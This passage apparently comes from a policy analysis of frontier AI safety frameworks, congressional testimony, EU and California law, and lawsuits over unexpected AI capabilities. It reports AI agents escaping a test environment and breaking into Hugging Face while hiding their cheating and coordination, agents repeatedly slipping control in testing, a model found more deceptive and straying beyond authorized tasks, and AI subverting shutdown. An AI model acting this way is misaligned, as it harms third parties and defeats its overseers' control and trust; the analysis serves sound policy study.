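Anthropic's 2024 review also found that the company had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Version 2.0, published that October, extended the three-month interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had rushed the testers. It also dropped the sixfold buffer. These changes may have improved each round of testing, but they left more time for a new ability to appear between rounds.

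Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, partly because "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The company added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research, which it feared could lead to "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI". But it no longer treated a model's early ability to survive and replicate as an automatic reason for stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the levels of this ability it first considered did not call for them.

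Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the clearest rule for cases where a company is unsure what a model can do. It required a full assessment if a model showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute on relevant tests, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If they could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

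The first of those phrases limited the protection, because Anthropic had to allow only for ordinary improvements after its tests, not surprising ones. The phrase would have excluded an advance like the discovery of step-by-step prompting.

Version 2.2 had a watch list for abilities without a threshold. Its one entry was cyber operations, which included finding new chains of zero-day flaws and carrying out large network intrusions. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider giving different users different levels of access. It left out persuasion because it did not understand the risk well enough.

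Anthropic promised that if it later identified another dangerous ability, it would define a threshold and safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. It could not fully keep this promise for an ability it discovered only after training.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. The company had not established that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company used the safeguards because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

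The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related material. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its network, to make the model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky says that the policy got departments with different priorities to work together on these measures, and that without it the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse.

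Anthropic tightened its safeguards in this case because of uncertainty, but there is little sign that the models' capabilities surprised it. The company had been preparing for ASL-3 since 2023. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. In its post announcing the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

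The company also made the standard easier to meet that same month. Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasonably argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeated its safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Karnofsky also says that protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

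OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company applied its safeguards for high biological capability without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

At ASL-3, it was practical to treat a model as dangerous when its capabilities were in doubt. Doing so at the next level would have been much harder, because version 2.2 called for security against theft by governments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need this security within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar.

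Karnofsky reports that this put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Williams and Freund call the incentive perverse, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling out this capability with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so the public got some of the protection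 even though Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold and dropped the language implying that Anthropic would pause. The company's announcement gave several reasons. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and the science of evaluation could not settle the doubtful cases. Governments had been slow to act and were putting competitiveness first. A company acting alone might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND, for example, had written that its highest security level for model weights was not currently possible.

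Anthropic's case for dropping the promise to pause depends on combining ambiguous thresholds with competition. Ambiguity alone does not justify the change, because version 2.2 already dealt with it by assuming the worst. Anthropic expected that if it paused without convincing evidence of danger, less careful rivals would move ahead and set the pace. Karnofsky thought such a pause would mostly look like crying wolf. He expected a long period in which the company could neither show that risks were low nor persuade others that they were high.

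#### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved stronger security against governments to the second. It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the company's overall risks and explain why it is going ahead. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding.

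Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met one of the Roadmap's goals on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its findings with those from reward programs run between April and September.

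Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, its term for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

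Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak protections, which is the situation Anthropic worried about most when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic can now consider competitors' models when it justifies its own risks, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve if that argument plays a major role.

#### How much the old promise had bound the company

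Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the new policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as its basic design principle. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The broader objection is that a promise to pause matters most when the evidence is unclear and pausing is expensive. If a company can withdraw the promise under those conditions, outsiders learn little from it about what the company will do.

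Karnofsky accepts much of this description but draws the opposite conclusion. He does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he would rather companies said so. He also argues that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. He concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

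Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but came to see it more favorably. They prefer honesty about constraints to a promise Anthropic would not keep, and they note that the earlier exception had already made the promise conditional. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

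The objection is strong against the pause, which Anthropic withdrew before having to test it, but weaker against the policy as a whole. The ASL-3 rules led the company to build expensive protections when the evidence was unclear, and those protections stayed in place after the rewrite.

### Later revisions and the rival frameworks

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. The threshold for automating AI research caused most of the difficulty. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, version 3.1 (2026) clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI improves, not doubling researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

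Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, narrowed the threshold. Under the April wording, it might have been enough for progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Under the July wording, progress must also be twice the fastest extended rate the company has seen without significant help from AI. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate and AI only kept it at the usual rate, that does not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, where previously it was enough that it could. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

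The revisions broadened some criteria and narrowed others. In version 3.1, the threshold for new biological or chemical weapons covered only damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, it includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but applies only if the model can replace scarce, world-leading expertise. Previously, the model only had to give significant help.

The following table compares version 3.4 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025).

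| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for models that are significantly more capable or pose significantly greater risks | Each new frontier model before release, agents that substantially advance capability, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains | Regular tests of the strongest models, plus tests of models with exceptional gains |
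| Safety margin | No fixed number | No fixed number, but tests try to bring out what a capable attacker could achieve | An alert threshold below each critical level, which the company can adjust |
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, and early work on loss of control |
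| Abilities not on the list | Risk Reports explain how the company chooses which threats to assess | Research categories for possible dangers that do not yet have thresholds | The company can add critical levels as its research develops |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical intervals for testing. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and included a process for finding dangers not yet identified. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies later dropped these figures, as Anthropic dropped its fourfold interval. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

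None of the frameworks sets out a fixed response to an ability nobody had listed. OpenAI's rule on smaller updates allows for an unexpected level of capability, but only in skills the company already knows to measure. Google DeepMind's alert threshold gives early warning only of dangers the company has already defined.

Anthropic says in version 3.4 that "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". In these statements, Anthropic acknowledges that it could be surprised but does not commit to any particular action if it is.

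### Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview five days after version 3.1 of the RSP took effect. The system card acknowledged that the RSP did not require this. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks that the model's hacking skills could have crossed.

Under OpenAI's framework, the same skills would almost certainly have counted as high cyber capability, a level that includes automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws. OpenAI would then have needed adequate safeguards before release. It could still have made the model public, as it did when it broadly released later models with strong hacking skills.

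Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, the day Mythos Preview entered internal use. Williams and Freund note that the company gave no explanation in the policy and suggest that it may have considered cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Under the old watch list, the company was supposed to consider staged releases and different levels of access for models with advanced hacking skills, which is very close to what it did in Project Glasswing.

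The timing doesn't show that one event caused the other. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, starting long before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether early results from the model influenced the final text. Version 3.1 later made it clearer that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said it made the changes in that version in response to readers' questions, and nothing public connects them to the announcement five days later.

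The old watch list would not have forced Anthropic to withhold the model either, since it required the company only to consider restrictions. Under both versions of the policy, the decision was up to Anthropic's leaders. They chose a stricter restriction than the policy required because of an ability it didn't cover. This is evidence that a company may do more than its framework requires, but Anthropic could also have chosen not to withhold the model without breaking its policy.

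### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the Mythos decision but had a different cause. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

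These findings concern the model's conduct, not its capabilities, so the case is not evidence that a company held back a product because of an unexpected capability. The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework cover dangerous abilities and set no limit on deceptiveness. Jain referred to company standards, but it is unclear from the reported account whether a written rule required the decision or managers made it based on the evidence.

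The case shows that a company sometimes abandons a planned launch because of its own tests, and that a framework built around capabilities can miss problems serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic's statement about accelerating research

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for automating AI research in an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic said it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met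 the threshold.

Anthropic said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This explains an apparent contradiction with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The threshold can be met if the company either observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of it.

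This is almost the reverse of a surprise claim, because Anthropic acted on something it expected. Including expectations in the rule makes sense for a danger that may be hard to see until late. Benchmark results show how fast research was moving when people built the models, so a company that waits for them will react late. However, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot check the forecast as they might check a test result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

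Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, externally reviewed Risk Reports, and records of all critical AI development for other AI systems to search for signs of trouble. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It is unclear whether its promises about "highly capable" models already apply. The policy uses that term for a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold, or in some cases one it will soon develop, but the filing does not name a model.

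The old policy, version 2.2, would have required more, because a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress needed at least the security standard meant to stop theft by governments. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 based its new threshold on Anthropic's earlier working definition of that ability. The wording has changed since, and version 2.2 applied to what a particular model could do, so the November statement doesn't prove that the old rule would have forced a pause. But the statement came less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the original filing that the company will not slow frontier development on its own.

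### From rules to judgment

Companies have tightened safeguards in response to uncertainty when the burden was manageable. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic followed a written rule for models whose danger it could not rule out. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview in response to a leap in capability, but that decision came from the company's leaders rather than its policy.

It is harder to show that unforeseen capabilities have loosened commitments. Anthropic's record of changes from 2023 to July 2026 attributes no revision to a particular model doing something unforeseen. The company cited the limits of its tests when it dropped the sixfold buffer, and ambiguous thresholds when it dropped the promise to pause. These are measurement problems, which can arise even when a model improves as expected. Anthropic also cited competition and politics in 2026, and commercial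 pressure may also have mattered. Public documents do not show how much each factor mattered, or whether Anthropic would have kept the promise to pause with better tests.

The move from rules to judgment is much better documented. Anthropic replaced fixed intervals, buffers and lists of required safeguards with reports, goals and "strong arguments". Judgment has an advantage over rules when an ability is not on any list, as with Mythos Preview under version 3.1, but it makes a company's conduct harder to predict and check. Anthropic could say exactly how late its tests were under the first policy. It now commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

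## Claims of unexpected capability in testimony and lawmaking

A company can rewrite its own safety framework in weeks, but a law is much harder to change, so lawmakers need to know whether a warning about AI is based on a trend or on unexpected capabilities. If executives say that within three years models will be able to help people make biological weapons, a legislature can write a rule about biological weapons and set a date. If they say that nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, the legislature can't list the dangers in advance. It then needs more general measures, such as open-ended testing, incident reports and the power to withdraw a model, or it can try to stop development altogether. Executives have given Congress both kinds of warning, sometimes in the same statement.

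### What executives told senators in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on May 16, 2023, at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). He said he was particularly worried about the models' growing ability to persuade and manipulate people, with an election due the following year. He was warning that an existing ability was improving, though he gave no figures.

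Altman wanted a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability, and he also called for safety tests and independent audits. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He said a threshold of computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a license, but he preferred to define the abilities themselves, such as helping to create new biological agents. A list of defined abilities would not have helped the agency with dangers nobody had foreseen.

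Two months earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". He concluded that nobody knew the full range of plausible misuses either. Willison reproduces the post in *4 items tagged "jackclark"*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee on July 25, 2023, and argued mainly from a trend. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he called progress "predictable" and said that the power of an AI system could be roughly measured by multiplying three quantities: the number of chips used to train it, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of those chips, which was doubling every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, which was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times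 a year, or 32 to 400 times in two years.

That calculation forecasts a model's inputs but not its capabilities. For some evidence of capabilities, Amodei described a six-month study in which Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to test whether its models could supply steps in making biological weapons that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models supplied some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps in two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

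Senators could check this forecast later because it named an ability and a period, July 2025 to July 2026. The warning was useful for planning because, two months before that period began, Anthropic could no longer rule out this danger and gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

Near the end of the testimony, Amodei also appealed to unexpected behavior, saying it was not easy to know everything an AI system might do wrong "without broadly deploying it to users". This is in some tension with his main proposal that new models should have to pass safety tests during development and again before release. To address the problem, he proposed funding research on measurement, preferably through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. He also accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this might be necessary.

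### Later statements to government

Altman's next appearance before Congress, on May 8, 2025, had a different emphasis. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China, Fortune (2025) reports, he stressed that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. He had not necessarily changed his mind about where the technology was going. A predictable trend can be a reason to hurry as well as a reason for caution, because a country can estimate how far it would fall behind if it paused.

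Clark also argued from a trend in June 2025, when he testified to a House committee on competition with China. He expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months and called for federal action before then.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office in 2026, during an investigation, that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. Those events concern the agents' conduct and OpenAI's security more than the agents' capabilities, but the disclosure gave officials a count of what had already gone wrong, which forecasts could not provide.

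### The dispute between Jack Clark and David Sacks

Clark combined the two kinds of warning in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay published on October 13, 2025, that began as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light goes on, the shapes are alive. Clark called today's AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and wrote that developers grow it rather than build it and do not fully understand the result.

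Clark based the argument from surprise on a decade of watching "wild new capabilities emerging as a consequence of computational scale". The most recent example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed many more signs than earlier models of acting as though it knew it was an AI system. But Clark also wrote that the scaling laws had "delivered on their promise", and recalled telephoning Amodei over the years to say how worrying it was that Amodei kept being right. AI companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on the prediction that scaling would keep producing more capable models. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can be confident that the next model will be more capable without knowing what new things it will do.

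Clark's requests were fairly modest. In the essay, Clark urges the public to force companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. The essay does not call for licenses or a pause.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X the next day. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has come to control the agency meant to regulate it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

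Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei rebutted the accusation a week later and pointed to common ground with Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, according to Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

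#### The evidence for each side

Sacks was right that Anthropic used warnings of danger to argue for regulation. The strongest evidence for his view is Amodei's 2023 testimony, where Amodei suggested that legislation could require safety tests "for all models" and set standards they must pass before deployment. A large company can afford such tests more easily than a startup. Clark also wrote in his essay that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a description of a strategy.

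The law that Anthropic backed does not fit the accusation well. In September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, the company endorsed it. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic but not most startups. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have been principally responsible for the law, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote, drawing on a report from experts the governor had convened. Anthropic had given only lukewarm support to SB 1047, Wiener's stricter 2024 bill. It first asked for amendments and later said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

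Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not prove that it acted selflessly. The company already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law required little change from it and obliged large rivals to follow similar practices. But requiring Google and Meta to publish their safety policies does not keep new companies out of the market.

Clark's post about GPT-4 also shows that this concern about hidden abilities was at least two and a half years old. That makes it less likely that he invented it for the 2025 debate, although he could both sincerely believe it and benefit from it. Sacks, who has since left the White House, repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The available evidence supports Sacks's description of Anthropic's method, warning and then asking for rules, much better than his account of its purpose.

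### How laws deal with abilities nobody has listed

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most demanding category if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Nobody has to predict what a model might do to apply this threshold, but it counts only the computing used in training and misses the gains that users get by letting a finished model work for longer.

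If a model turns out to be stronger than expected from its training, the Act allows the European Commission to place it in the demanding category because of its capabilities or impact, even if it falls below the threshold. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

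- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and their tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behavior and emergent properties. This requirement addresses unexpected behavior more directly than anything else in these texts. Its weakness is that the company does most of the exploration and decides how much is enough.

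Another provision could help regulators check claims of unexpected capability. Signatories that define tiers of dangerous capability must estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. If a company later announced an unexpected leap, regulators could compare the announcement with the forecast the company had already given them, though the public might not see that forecast.

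#### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses a computing-power threshold, but it is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law leaves most of the content of these documents to the company. Amodei had proposed in 2023 that models be required to pass particular tests, but the law does not require this.

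The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company that failed to assess an ability nobody could have foreseen would probably not have broken this part of the law. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers actual effects as well as "reasonably foreseeable" ones.

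California therefore depends heavily on incident reports to catch problems nobody foresaw. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the attack, so it illustrates how narrow the definition is.

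The best remaining argument for a mandatory report would rely on a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But the clause applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's lawyers and the state could reasonably disagree about both conditions. The EU's Code is clearer about cyberattacks, since it gives signatories five days to report serious ones that involve their models. However, the Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so its reach over experimental versions is less certain.

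#### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a much more drastic approach. They proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Sanders justified this partly by saying, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that the leaders of the major AI companies "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully ...". Clark had made almost the same admission a year earlier in support of transparency, so similar admissions have been used to argue for rules of different strictness.

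Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by what they can do and does not mention computing power. One definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The modification clause would cover a model whose full ability appears only after further training or with better tools. The other definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity".

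According to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. This is meant to stop a dangerous system earlier, when it has some of the abilities that superintelligence would need. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. Because the bill relies on a list of precursors, it would catch a model with an unlisted ability only if the model also had a listed one. It could also ban many ordinary models if it defined the traits too broadly, which is the objection in Reason's headline.

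The general definition of superintelligence would cover some unexpected capabilities that the list would miss, because it depends on a model's overall level of ability. It would not cover a model with one exceptional and dangerous skill but otherwise modest abilities. For such cases, the new agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal.

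The ban also covers development, so a developer could train a model in good faith and learn only after finishing it that an unexpected ability made it illegal. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The summary applies them to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, which suggests, but does not establish, that intent would matter. The bill has not become law.

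The three approaches compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the strictest duties apply | Applies above 10^26 operations | No threshold in the sponsors' summary |
| Listed capabilities or dangers | Four risks in the Code | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, escape from control | Human-level ability across many tasks, ability to disempower humanity, "precursor" traits |
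| Process | Risk assessment, testing and safeguards | A published framework and reports | Federal review and monitoring |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Best chance of catching an unlisted ability | Open-ended testing, or a decision by the Commission | An incident report, or a test the company chose to run | The general definition, or monitoring by the agency |

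Suppose a new model turned out to be able to manipulate financial markets, an ability none of these texts names. The European Code most clearly requires the developer to look for and assess such an ability. In California, the developer would have to act only if its own framework covered the risk or the harm fitted one of the law's categories. Under the proposed ban, the outcome would depend on how capable the model was in other areas and how closely the agency was watching.

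### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack

When a law does not cover an unforeseen ability, people harmed by that ability can still sue, and a central question is often whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

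The state is suing under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its power to stop public nuisances, rather than for ordinary negligence. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. For that claim, the promises matter as much as what the company could have predicted.

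Negligence cases are still a good guide to how California's courts think about foresight. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car hit a man who could not get out of a telephone booth beside a busy road. The state's supreme court held that only the general character of the accident had to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happened. A car had hit a booth at the same place before. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would only have needed to foresee that models with strong hacking skills might escape a weak test environment and attack someone else's computers, not that hundreds of agents would coordinate an attack on this particular company.

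In its complaint, the state alleges both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was a "predictable result" of the company's culture. These claims are compatible, because a company may be unable to predict when its models will cause harm but still be able to foresee that they need safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. If the state proves this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect trouble.

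A claim of unexpected capability would not help OpenAI much either. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack but none to leave the test environment. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills, so it could not plausibly claim to be unaware that they might have some. If the company was surprised, it was by how the agents used those skills.

#### How warnings can help either side

The state uses OpenAI's warnings as evidence that the company knew about the danger. The complaint says that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It is hard for a company to claim in court that it never considered a danger it had warned the public about.

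Other plaintiffs have used similar arguments. A public interest law group that sued over the same attack in September alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In a separate case about harm to users, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until OpenAI adopts safety measures that the company itself has said are needed.

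A company that openly said its models were unpredictable can also use those warnings in its defense, arguing that it did not deceive anyone about the risk. It can add that the whole field lacks reliable ways to control such models, so even a careful developer might have failed. OpenAI's public response to California hints at this defense. The company said the issue was faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

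That defense works better against the charge of deception than against the charge of carelessness. American courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless. If nobody can reliably control these models, that is a reason to contain them better during tests, or not to run the most dangerous tests.

A specific warning helps a plaintiff more than a general one. Amodei named biological weapons and a period of two to three years in his testimony, so a court could ask what Anthropic did about them in that time. Clark's statement that developers are growing systems they do not fully understand would show that Anthropic expected surprises, but not which precautions it should have taken. If a model caused harm through an ability that nobody had suspected, a general warning like Clark's might be the only evidence of foresight, and it would be fairly weak.

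If courts treat every specific warning as an admission, lawyers will advise executives to say less or keep their warnings vague, and legislators will lose the specific forecasts most useful to them. But a company can announce that its models are unpredictable and carry on as before if courts accept warnings as an excuse. Mandatory incident reporting avoids part of this problem because companies cannot protect themselves by keeping quiet. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

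## How credibly companies report surprises

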